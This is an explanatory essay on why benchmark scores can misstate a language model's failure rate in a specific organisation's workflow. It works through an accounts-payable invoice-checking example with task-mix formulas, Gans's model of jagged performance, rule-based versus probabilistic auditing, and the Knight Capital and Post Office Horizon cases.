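# Why a model's benchmark performance may not predict its failures in a particular organisation's workflow

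## What a benchmark score measures and what an organisation needs to know

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of grading the answers. A benchmark score is the average result over those items, usually the share that a model answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and organisations often use them to choose one because reading a published result takes far less work than trying each candidate on real tasks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes benchmarks as a common measurement instrument that is particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but adds that they cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have.

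Benchmarks are poor at predicting failures in a particular organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world performance, and concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. To see where the prediction can go wrong, one has to know what goes into a score and what an organisation wants to learn from it.

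### A language model in an accounts department

The models are mostly language models. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how they work. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Software around the model picks one token by a fixed policy, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on numerical weights, which are set by training on a very large body of text and stay the same while people use the model. A language model is therefore a probabilistic model, meaning that it learned its behaviour statistically from data, whereas rule-based software follows conditions that people wrote down.

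A hypothetical manufacturing firm's accounts department receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. Before paying, its clerks compare each invoice with the firm's records. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation*, a manual page for accounting software, gives the usual terms for this. Two-way matching compares the unit price on the invoice with the price on the purchase order, and three-way matching also compares the quantity billed with the quantity on the goods receipt. Price differences within a set tolerance pass. The department wants a language model to do this checking and, for each invoice, either approve payment or refer it to a clerk.

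Software firms already build systems of this kind. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists, among many business agents, one for two-way and three-way matching that accounts for tolerances, limits, earlier invoices, custom fields and "even customer-specific logic". Because that logic differs from firm to firm, a general score may not show how well a model will handle a particular firm's rules.

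The workflow is the sequence of steps, people, tools and rules by which an organisation gets a piece of work done. In the accounts department, it begins when a supplier's email arrives and ends when the bank transfers the money or a clerk settles the query. The model handles part of this work as one component of the deployed system, which also includes its instructions, settings, tools, data sources and checks. For the invoices, these would include the prompt that states the tolerances, the program that turns a scanned page into text, access to the order database, and perhaps a rule that sends every invoice above €10,000 to a person. Changing any of these can change the decision on some invoices even if the model stays the same. Lin therefore recommends that evaluators test the deployed configuration rather than the base model.

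### How a benchmark turns the same job into a number

A benchmark item is a single question or problem, with any material the model needs to solve it. The grader is the procedure that scores the answer. NAAIMES, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union that work on AI measurement, describes the common types of grader in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). If an item has a definite answer, a short program can compare the model's reply with it. If many replies would be acceptable, evaluators often have a second language model score the reply against a rubric with explicit criteria for each level. NAAIMES advises checking the second model's scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

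Two published benchmarks grade invoice tasks quite differently. In one item from *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system receives six invoices to match line by line against orders and receipts. It passes if it posts all the fully matching invoices and no others to the ledger, and its final report lists exactly the right discrepancies. A system that handles five of the six invoices correctly fails the item.

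Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, test whether a model can build an invoice-checking agent, which then reviews 60 invoices that were unavailable while it was being built. They give a weight of 0.3 to correctly deciding whether to flag an invoice and another 0.3 to the share of faulty invoices flagged, because they regard a missed fault as the costly error in accounts work. Naming the right kind of fault has a weight of 0.2, as does the quality of the stated reason, which a language model judges.

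The same work can receive different scores, all of them correct, depending on how it is graded. Suppose that 12 of 60 invoices are faulty, and that a system approves three of those 12 but decides every other invoice correctly. It has made the right decision on 57 of the 60 invoices (95%) and caught nine of the 12 faulty ones (75%). If the invoices came in ten batches of six, a batch passed only when every decision in it was right, and the three errors fell in different batches, the system would pass seven of the ten batches (70%).

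Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical analysis of what benchmarks can establish, write the error behind a score as an average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of the *n* items, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its correct answer, and *ℓ* is the metric. In the simplest case, *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a score of 95% corresponds to an average of 0.05.

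People who read a benchmark score usually want to know how the model will perform on questions outside the benchmark. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring the second from the first. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be drawn independently from the same distribution, that is, from one population of possible cases with fixed frequencies. There must also be enough of them. With 200 items and a score of 95%, the random selection of items alone gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the error rate on similar questions might be 2% or 8%.

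Even when all three conditions hold, "similar" still means similar to the benchmark. Nobody drew the items from the accounts department's inbox.

### What the department needs to know

For the department, a failure is any outcome it would not accept. Before adopting the system, the department needs to know how often failures will occur, which invoices they will affect, what they will cost, and whether anyone will notice them.

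A benchmark score seems to show how often a system will fail, but the cost of those failures depends on their type. At a 5% failure rate, a firm that processes 2,000 invoices a month would have 100 failures, mainly of two types. The system may refer a good invoice to a clerk, who spends ten minutes on it at a cost of, say, €6. Or it may approve a faulty invoice, and the firm loses the overpayment, say €800 on average. With 90 needless referrals and 10 wrong approvals, the month's failures would cost €8,540, while 10 needless referrals and 90 wrong approvals would cost €72,060 at the same failure rate.

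Wrong approvals are also much harder to detect than needless referrals. A clerk who reviews a needless referral finds out within minutes that nothing is wrong, but a wrongly approved invoice looks exactly like a correctly approved one. Someone may discover the error when reconciling the supplier's account or at the annual audit, or no one may ever discover it. An overpaid supplier has little reason to report the error. A department that counts only the errors it discovers will therefore underestimate its failure rate, most of all for wrong approvals, which cost more.

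What the department can do about the failures depends on which invoices fail. If the failures are concentrated in credit notes, the clerks can keep processing those themselves. If there is no visible pattern, the department can catch the failures only by checking every invoice a second time, which would remove much of the saving.

None of these questions has a general answer, so *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft method for designing such assessments, starts from the organisation's own objectives. Answering the questions does not settle whether to adopt the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that interpreting a score and making a decision based on it are separate steps, and that a decision rule has to reflect how much each possible action is worth for the intended purpose. The department's clerks also make mistakes, so a model that fails 5% of the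 time could be an improvement or much worse, depending on the clerks' error rate.

### From "95% on the benchmark" to "5% failures here"

The department's failure rate is an average of the same form as the benchmark's error, with every part replaced. The deployed system and the people around it take the place of *f*, the department's own invoices take the place of the items, and its idea of an acceptable outcome takes the place of *ℓ*. Carrying the 5% across treats the replacements as making no difference. Spelled out, this amounts to six assumptions:

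- The task mix, meaning the share of each kind of case, is the same in the department's invoices as in the benchmark.
- Invoices and instructions reach the system in the wording and format that the benchmark used, and the result of one run is typical of the next.
- The suppliers and transactions behind the invoices belong to the same population as those behind the benchmark's items.
- The people who prepare the inputs and act on the outputs affect the result no more than they did in the test.
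- The grader passes an answer exactly when the department would accept the outcome.
- The version of the model in use, with its settings and the system around it, is the version that was in the test.

The wording of requests, the grading criteria and the model version can each differ between a benchmark and an ordinary office, even when nobody has made a mistake. Benchmarks put each question in one fixed wording, as *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) points out, while people phrase the same request in many ways. A grader that checks only the decision to approve will pass an invoice that the system has booked to the wrong cost centre, and the department will have to correct it. The model's name is not enough to identify the version. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the provider and all relevant settings as well, because different providers may serve the same underlying model with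 materially different capabilities.

Measurement specialists call these problems of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing one set out to measure. NAAIMES uses external validity to mean whether results from test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. A benchmark could be an excellent measure of careful document comparison, and so have construct validity. But if its invoices are clean and typed, its external validity is in doubt for a firm whose suppliers send photographs of crumpled paper.

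Differences in task mix, wording or population are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. Shift can also come from changes in the firm itself. If the firm buys a subsidiary in another country, its invoices change suddenly, and a figure that was sound in March may be useless in April. Distribution shift can also reduce failures. A benchmark designer may have filled the test with difficult invoices to separate strong models from weak ones, in which case a department with simple orders and regular suppliers could see a failure rate far below 5%. Distribution shift therefore makes the benchmark figure unreliable without showing whether it is too high or too low. The estimate can even be roughly right by accident if two broken assumptions offset each other.

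### Ranking, level and particular failures

How much a broken assumption matters depends on what the department wants the score to predict. It might want to know how the available models rank, how well the system will perform, or which invoices it will fail on.

Ranking models is the least demanding use of a benchmark. Suppose model A scores 95% and model B 90%, but on the department's invoices they would manage 85% and 78%. A is still the right choice, although the department will see 300 failures a month where it expected 100. Anything that makes the cases similarly harder for all models lowers their scores without changing their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat claims about rankings as more modest and better supported than claims about absolute error rates. But if A leads because it does better on long contracts in legal English, and the department never sees any, B may be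 the better choice.

The department needs the level to set its budget and staffing, and to decide whether to adopt any model at all. The level is much more exposed to error, because each of the six assumptions directly affects it.

Even a perfectly accurate failure rate does not identify which cases will fail. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) says that aggregate scores can make a model appear broadly competent even when its strengths and weaknesses are concentrated. Suppose the department gets 100 failures in 2,000 invoices, and 80 of them occur among its 120 credit notes. If the department knows this, it can send all credit notes to a clerk, which leaves the system with 20 failures in 1,880 invoices and cuts its failure rate from 5% to about 1%.

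*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a language model's errors can be predicted. It pairs the model with an "assessor", which estimates how likely the model is to get each prompt wrong, and scores the pair by how many prompts it must reject to keep errors within a given tolerance. In the accounts department, the rejected prompts would be the referrals. A somewhat weaker model whose errors an assessor can predict might then serve the department better than a stronger model with unpredictable errors.

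## What can be specified and audited in rule-based software and in a probabilistic model

The accounts department could also buy rule-based software for its invoices. A common argument for such software is that people can specify and audit it in ways they cannot with a probabilistic model. The argument is sound where someone can write down the right decision in advance. It is a weaker reason to expect good results, because software that follows written rules can still fail badly in use.

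### Three rules for an invoice

A specification is a statement, written in advance, of what a program must do with every input it may receive. For the invoice check it could consist of three rules:

1. Refer the invoice to a clerk if its unit price differs from the price on the purchase order by more than 2% of the purchase-order price.
2. Refer it if the quantity billed is greater than the quantity on the goods receipt.
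3. Refer it if the total, including tax, is more than €10,000.

The program approves all remaining invoices. Wording such as "of the purchase-order price" can change whether an invoice is approved. If the order price is €50.00 and the invoice price is €51.01, the difference is 2.02% of the order price but 1.98% of the invoice price. If the programmer divided by the invoice price by mistake, the program would approve an invoice that rule 1 sends to a clerk.

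Mistakes like this appear only near a limit, so testers choose values on either side of it. With an order price of €50.00, the program should approve €51.00 and €49.00 and refer €51.01 and €48.99. With 100 units on the receipt, it should accept a bill for 100 and refer one for 101. Totals of €10,000.00 and €10,000.01 test the third rule. The tester knows the right answer to each case before running the program because the rules determine it. Testers call the source of the right answer a test oracle. Here the oracle is the specification, and it works for any invoice a tester invents. For messier invoices, the oracle is usually a clerk, who needs several minutes for each one and may disagree with a colleague.

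Written rules also make a decision traceable. If a supplier asks why the firm has not paid, the log shows that rule 2 applied because the supplier billed for 103 units and the firm received 100. A developer can point to the line of code that compares the two numbers. If the firm finds that a rule was wrong, it can also search for every past decision that used that rule.

A language model can write out a reason for its decision, but that reason is also generated output and may not reflect the process that produced the decision, even when the decision is correct. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) contrasts generative models with expert systems, an earlier kind of AI whose inference rules people could inspect. Auditors of a generative model can store the prompt, model version and output, and can rerun a case with one detail altered to see whether the decision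 changes, but they will not find a line of code to correct.

The difference also matters when the department changes its policy. If it raises the price tolerance from 2% to 3%, the only invoices whose outcome can change are those with a price difference above 2% and up to 3% that also pass the other two rules. The developer reruns all the old tests and expects new results only for those invoices. Changing "2%" to "3%" in a model's prompt could change the decision on any invoice, even one whose price matches exactly. Pan and colleagues advise organisations to document every change to a prompt, model or tool and to retest the affected parts, but with a model it is hard to know which parts are affected. A new version of the model can also get cases wrong that the old one handled correctly.

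### Why a few tests can stand for many invoices

Rule 1 sorts invoices into three groups: price too low, price within tolerance and price too high. Rules 2 and 3 each sort them into two. Together they create 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 classes, and the program's decision depends only on the class:

$$f(x) = g(c(x))$$

Here *x* is an invoice, *c*(*x*) is its class, and *g* gives the decision for each class. One test from each class establishes the decision for every invoice in that class, and the eight boundary tests check that *c* assigns invoices near the boundaries to the right classes. Twenty tests can therefore represent millions of possible invoices.

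The tests justify this conclusion only if someone has also read the program and confirmed that it makes these comparisons and no others. If a programmer had added an exception for one supplier, that supplier's invoices would form a separate class, and all twenty tests could pass without covering it.

Nobody has written a *c*(*x*) for a language model. The model computes its decision from all the tokens in the prompt, so the supplier's name, the order of the lines or the date format could each affect it. The department can sort its invoices into classes for testing, but nothing in the model's weights forces it to treat the members of a class alike. A correct decision at €50.40 does not guarantee a correct one at €50.41. A good model will very probably get both right, but the evidence for that has to come from measurement. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and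 colleagues (2026) rerun tasks with reordered data fields, different date formats and renamed parameters, and compare the accuracy with that of the original runs.

### Three senses of "probabilistic"

People call a system probabilistic for at least three reasons, and the reasons are easy to confuse. The system may make a random choice while it runs, as a language model does when the software around it draws the next token at random. Its behaviour may come from statistical learning, which is what "probabilistic model" means here. Or its output may itself be a probability, such as a 7% risk that a payment is fraudulent. The three properties occur in different combinations:

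| System | Random choice while running | Learned from data | Output is a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three invoice rules | No | No | No |
| The same rules, plus a random 5% of invoices sent for audit | Yes | No | No |
| Language model with random sampling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model that always takes the likeliest token | No | Yes | No |
| Model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis | No | Yes | Yes |

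A program that makes random choices can still have a complete specification. For the random audit, it is "Select each invoice with a probability of 5%." Nobody can predict which invoices the program will select, but testers can check that it meets the specification by counting the selections over several thousand invoices.

Removing a language model's randomness does not supply a specification either. Most providers offer a setting that makes the model always choose the most likely token. The department could then replay a disputed decision, though the replay may not match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which may vary with server load. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model chooses.

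If the department removes this variation as well, the system will always give the same answer to the same invoice, but the department still won't know whether that answer is right. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy for this reason. If a system succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 0 if the system succeeds in half its runs, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails.

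An auditor needs a statement of what a model's answers should be, so that a wrong answer counts as a departure from it. A fixed model's weights determine every answer, as a finished program determines its own behaviour, but they contain no such statement. The department can supply one by putting its three rules in the prompt. This specifies the model's task and gives testers an oracle, but it does not guarantee that the model will follow the rules.

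If the three rules covered the whole job, the department would have no reason to use a model. It wants one because some suppliers send photographs, some bill "2 boxes" for an order of 100 pieces, and some write "price as agreed with Martin in March". Nobody can write a complete rule for what counts as an agreed price in an email, so rule-based software for that part of the work would also lack an adequate specification. Part of the apparent difference between the two kinds of system therefore comes from the jobs people give them.

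### Written rules that failed in use

Even for the simple part of the job, a program can follow its specification exactly and still lose the firm money. Suppose a supplier delivers 100 units, bills for 60, and a week later bills for another 60. Each invoice passes rule 2 because 60 is less than 100, so the firm pays for 120 units. Every boundary test also passes, because the mistake is in the rule itself, which should compare the number of units received with the total billed so far. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the rule with its purpose.

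Bad data can do similar damage. Knight Capital, a US brokerage whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares, ran a disaster-recovery exercise with test data over a weekend in October 2011. That Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still generating live price quotes from the test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes this episode and a far larger one the following summer.

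The second loss began with a faulty release. Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

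When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Staff trying to stop the problem removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to fail in the same way. Before trading started, an internal system had sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

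The case supports the argument for written rules in one respect. The SEC could name the function Knight had moved, the year Knight moved it and the server the technician missed, whereas nobody can reconstruct a decision that arises from billions of weights in a comparable way. But the SEC's explanation came afterwards, and during the 45 minutes Knight's staff could not find the cause in their own code.

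Traceability also depends on the people who control the code and the records. Fujitsu developed Horizon, the accounting system in the UK Post Office's branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, which published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, found that bugs in the version called Horizon Online produced illusory gains and losses in branch accounts. Some employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this. The inquiry also concluded, as RTÉ reported, that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" while it prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran the branches. Many of them had to repay false shortfalls, often of tens of thousands of pounds, according to the BBC. Horizon was conventional software, so its developers could in principle trace a false shortfall to its cause, but this was little help to sub-postmasters when their accusers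 treated Horizon's figures as proof.

Power Peg contained its fault for seven years without causing a loss, because nothing called it. A program's failure rate depends on how many faults it has and how often its users reach them. John Musa, a software engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, based a testing method on this in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists the operations users will carry out and the probability of each. Testers choose cases in those proportions, so that the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use. The faulty rule 2 would almost never matter in a firm whose suppliers send one invoice per delivery, but it could cause losses every week in a firm whose suppliers bill in instalments. A single failure rate for the program would be wrong for at least one of these firms, even though both run the same code.

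Software engineers accepted decades ago that a reliability figure for ordinary code applies only to a particular pattern of use. Pan and colleagues apply the same principle to AI, arguing that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions.

### Proofs about code that a model wrote

Even with a good operational profile, testing covers only a sample of inputs, while a formal proof can cover all of them. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, point out that verification, unlike testing, can show the absence of bugs. Such proofs used to take experts years to write.

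Language models have made formal proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated the expected result of each test as a property of the compiled program, Claude wrote the proof, and a small proof-checking program accepted or rejected it. The checker would reject a faulty proof however Claude had arrived at it. A probabilistic model can therefore produce rule-based software with a stronger guarantee than most human programmers provide.

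A proof guarantees only the property it proves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for any input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 entry points on a modelled processor and operating system. They do not show that the libraries have no other bugs. A similar proof for the invoice program would show that no invoice could crash it, but the program could still overpay suppliers.

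To rule out overpayment, someone has to specify what a correct approval is and prove that the software meets that specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a "verified" label can mean little without one. They used other researchers' published method to have a Claude model write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal specification of their result, so the checker had established properties such as that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right.

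In a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues used their own method, which always tied the proof to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed tests that the model had not seen. A specification can be too weak. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but if the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

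### Rule-based checks around a model

The department can also keep the model and combine it with rule-based software. The model would turn each invoice, whether typed, scanned or photographed, into a short record of the supplier, order number, unit price, quantity, tax and total. An ordinary program would then apply the three rules to the record.

The program can also refuse any record with a missing field or an impossible date. It can multiply quantity by unit price, add the tax and compare the result with the total, which will not match if the model misreads 100 units as 700. The firm can let the model propose payments but not add suppliers or change bank details. Pan and colleagues recommend putting such limits in a separate component that the AI system cannot disable or alter. Knight lacked a check of this kind between its router and the market. According to the SEC's order, no control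 compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. That comparison would have worked whatever kind of software the router used.

A well-placed check gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model's accuracy. If the payment program blocks any payment over €10,000 that a person has not approved, and payments can reach the bank only through that program, no model error can cause a larger single payment without that approval. Rule 3 gives no such guarantee because it checks the total in the model's record rather than the payment itself. If the model reads €12,000 as €1,200, Rule 3 will not send the invoice to a clerk.

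None of these checks can show that the model has recorded the invoice correctly. Suppose a supplier has two open orders for the same part, each for 100 units at €50. The firm has received the first delivery but not the second, and the supplier sends an early invoice for the second with no order number. The model assigns the invoice to the first order. The format is correct, the totals add up, the record passes all three rules, and the firm pays for goods that have not arrived. The department could prevent this error by adding a rule that refers every invoice without an order number to a clerk, but the clerks would then have to process many of the untidy invoices that the department wanted the model to handle.

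## How the mix of tasks changes the failure rate

Some firms receive mostly tidy invoices and others mostly untidy ones, and a model usually makes more mistakes on the untidy ones. If a benchmark's mix of the two differs from a firm's, its score will misstate that firm's failure rate, even if the model handles each kind of invoice exactly as well at the firm as in the test.

### Two models and three kinds of invoice

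Suppose a benchmark contains typed invoices for a single delivery, invoices that cover several deliveries, and photographed invoices. The accounts department buys from many small workshops, so half of its invoices are photographs. It is choosing between two models:

| Kind of invoice | Share of benchmark | Share at the firm | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, single delivery | 60% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
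| Several deliveries | 30% | 30% | 5% | 6% |
| Photographed | 10% | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| **All, in the benchmark's mix** | | | **5.1%** | **6.2%** |
| **All, in the firm's mix** | | | **16.7%** | **7.0%** |

Each overall rate is a weighted average. For model A on the benchmark, it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.1%. With the firm's shares, it is 0.2 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 16.7%. On 2,000 invoices a month, model A would make 334 errors, rather than the 102 expected from its benchmark score. Model B would make 140, so a department that chose model A for its better score would get more than twice as many errors.

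To write this in general, let *e<sub>d</sub>* be a model's error rate on cases of kind *d*, *b<sub>d</sub>* their share of the benchmark and *w<sub>d</sub>* their share of the workflow. Then

$$E_{\text{workflow}} - E_{\text{benchmark}} = \sum_d w_d\, e_d - \sum_d b_d\, e_d = \sum_d (w_d - b_d)\, e_d$$

For model A, the typed invoices contribute (0.2 − 0.6) × 1% = −0.4 percentage points and the photographs contribute (0.5 − 0.1) × 30% = 12 points. Invoices for several deliveries contribute nothing, because their share is the same in both mixes. The total change is 11.6 points for model A and 0.8 points for model B.

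A gap therefore appears only when the mixes differ and the model's error rate varies between kinds of invoice. The gap can be at most the share of cases that would have to change kind to turn one mix into the other, multiplied by the difference between the model's highest and lowest error rates. Here that share is 40%. Model A's error rates span 29 points and model B's span 2, so the limits are 11.6 and 0.8 points. Both models reach their limit because the whole 40% moves from the invoices they handle best to the ones they handle worst.

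A much smaller change than this would reverse the ranking. If invoices for several deliveries stay at 30% of the total and photographs replace typed invoices, model B overtakes model A once photographs exceed about 14%, compared with 10% in the benchmark.

A model can also fail less often in the workflow than on the benchmark. A firm with large suppliers might receive no photographs, only typed invoices (90%) and invoices for several deliveries (10%). Model A would then have an error rate of 1.4%, far better than its benchmark result, and model B would have 6%.

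The department can also use the error rates for each kind of invoice to decide how to divide the work between the models, which it could not do from the overall scores. If it gave photographed invoices to model B and everything else to model A, its error rate would be 5.7%, lower than with either model alone.

Researchers have found the same mechanism in image recognition. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each test image a "confusion score", based on the probabilities a model assigns to the possible categories. Error rates were higher on images with higher scores, and the new datasets contained more of these images than the original test set. The paper identifies this shift towards confusing images as a major source of the drop in accuracy.

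### Gans's model of uneven performance

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, builds an economic theory of AI adoption on this mismatch. "Jagged" means that a system's performance is uneven across tasks, even similar-looking ones. Gans concludes that an organisation loses more when using the system than the benchmark suggests exactly when it relies most on the tasks the system handles worst.

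"Most" here has to mean "a larger share than in the benchmark". Suppose 50% of a firm's invoices are typed, 30% cover several deliveries and 20% are photographs. Model A handles typed invoices best, and they are the firm's most common kind, yet its error rate would be 8.0% instead of 5.1%. The share of photographs is twice that in the benchmark.

Gans (2026) explains the effect with a bridge in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work. The pylons are tasks that the AI gets right, and the planks between them are tasks for which it has to estimate an answer from the neighbouring pylons. Longer planks sag more. If planks of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, an engineer who averages their lengths gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short planks and 80% on long ones, so the average length underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8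 metres. A walker who is safe only on planks shorter than 6 metres would be wrong to trust the engineer's average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

The bridge is a special case of the task-mix formula. The engineer gives each type of span a share of 50%, while the walker's shares are 20% and 80%. The gap is (0.2 − 0.5) × 2 + (0.8 − 0.5) × 8 = 1.8 metres.

In the full model, the bridge becomes a line of tasks. Gans assumes that the correct answer changes along the line like a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, so the answer to one task gives some information about nearby tasks and less about distant ones. The tasks that the AI knows lie at random points on the line, following what statisticians call a Poisson process. For a task *x* between two neighbouring known points *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>i+1</sub>*, the AI makes the best possible estimate, and its expected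 squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x - x_i)(x_{i+1} - x)}{x_{i+1} - x_i}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length, so longer gaps have larger average errors.

Gans then assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the line, whereas the benchmark counts each gap once, however long it is. It follows that

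$$\frac{\text{average error in use}}{\text{average error on the benchmark}} = 1 + \text{CV}^2$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 and the mean is 5, so the ratio is 1 + 0.6² = 1.36, which is also 6.8 divided by 5. With points placed at random, CV is 1, and users experience twice the benchmark's average error.

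A better model does not necessarily reduce this ratio. With twice as many pylons, the spans would be 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average would halve to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, so the ratio would stay at 1.36. To reduce the ratio, a developer has to make performance more even, for example by adding training data for the tasks that the model handles worst.

Gans uses the ratio to explain why organisations adopt systems that disappoint their staff. Suppose the gaps are random and a firm will accept an average error up to some limit. If the benchmark error is between half that limit and the full limit, the firm will adopt the system, but its workers will experience an error above the limit.

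The ratio can never be less than 1, so in this version of the model a benchmark can never make a system look worse than it will be in use. That result assumes that work is spread evenly along the line, which gives long gaps the most use. A firm's work may instead cluster where the AI is reliable. A walker who spent 80% of the distance on 2-metre spans would experience an average span of 3.2 metres, below the engineer's average of 5. Some benchmarks also contain more difficult tasks than ordinary work does. Gans notes that BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, deliberately includes many rare ones, and treats it as a test of difficult cases rather than an estimate of average performance. The factor of two also follows from the model's assumptions, and no one has measured it in an organisation's workflow.

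Gans's practical advice, which does not depend on these assumptions, is that providers should publish scores for each category of task so that organisations can weight them by their own mix of tasks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, is usually reported as a single accuracy score. With the 57 separate scores, an engineering firm could give more weight to physics and none to world religions. An organisation that does not know its mix can still check how much error rates vary between categories. If they vary widely, the overall score is a weak guide to performance on any particular mix.

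### More questions of the same kind

The generalized accuracy that NIST defines covers questions outside the benchmark, but only similar ones, so the task mix stays the same.

NIST compared generalized accuracy with benchmark accuracy by evaluating 22 language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work, shows that the margins of error on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy, because that estimate has to allow for the chance that different questions would have given a different result. Some pairs of models therefore differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A small lead on a leaderboard may only reflect which questions the benchmark's designers chose.

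The NIST researchers also used generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. It also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. A chemical company whose staff asked mainly about chemistry should therefore expect a higher error rate than the overall score suggests. Estimating generalized accuracy would not correct for this, because the imagined larger set of questions has the same proportion of chemistry as the benchmark.

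For the invoices, too, a larger benchmark would give a more precise estimate for the benchmark's mix but bring it no closer to the firm's rate. If the benchmark had 10,000 items in its 60/30/10 mix, the margin of error around model A's 5.1% would be only about 0.4 percentage points, and the firm's 16.7% would be far outside it.

The department also cannot rely on its clerks to predict which invoices will be hard for a model. NIST found that question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models.

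### What reweighting cannot repair

When the department recalculates a score with its own shares, it assumes that its photographs are as hard as the benchmark's. They could easily be harder, for example because many of the workshops write their invoices by hand. Using *e<sub>d</sub><sup>B</sup>* for the error rate on the benchmark's cases of kind *d* and *e<sub>d</sub><sup>W</sup>* for the rate on the workflow's, the full gap is

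$$E_{\text{workflow}} - E_{\text{benchmark}} = \sum_d (w_d - b_d)\, e_d^{B} + \sum_d w_d\,\big(e_d^{W} - e_d^{B}\big)$$

Reweighting corrects only the first sum. If model A gets 45% of the firm's photographs wrong instead of 30%, the second sum is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points. The department would calculate a failure rate of 16.7%, but the actual rate would be 24.2%.

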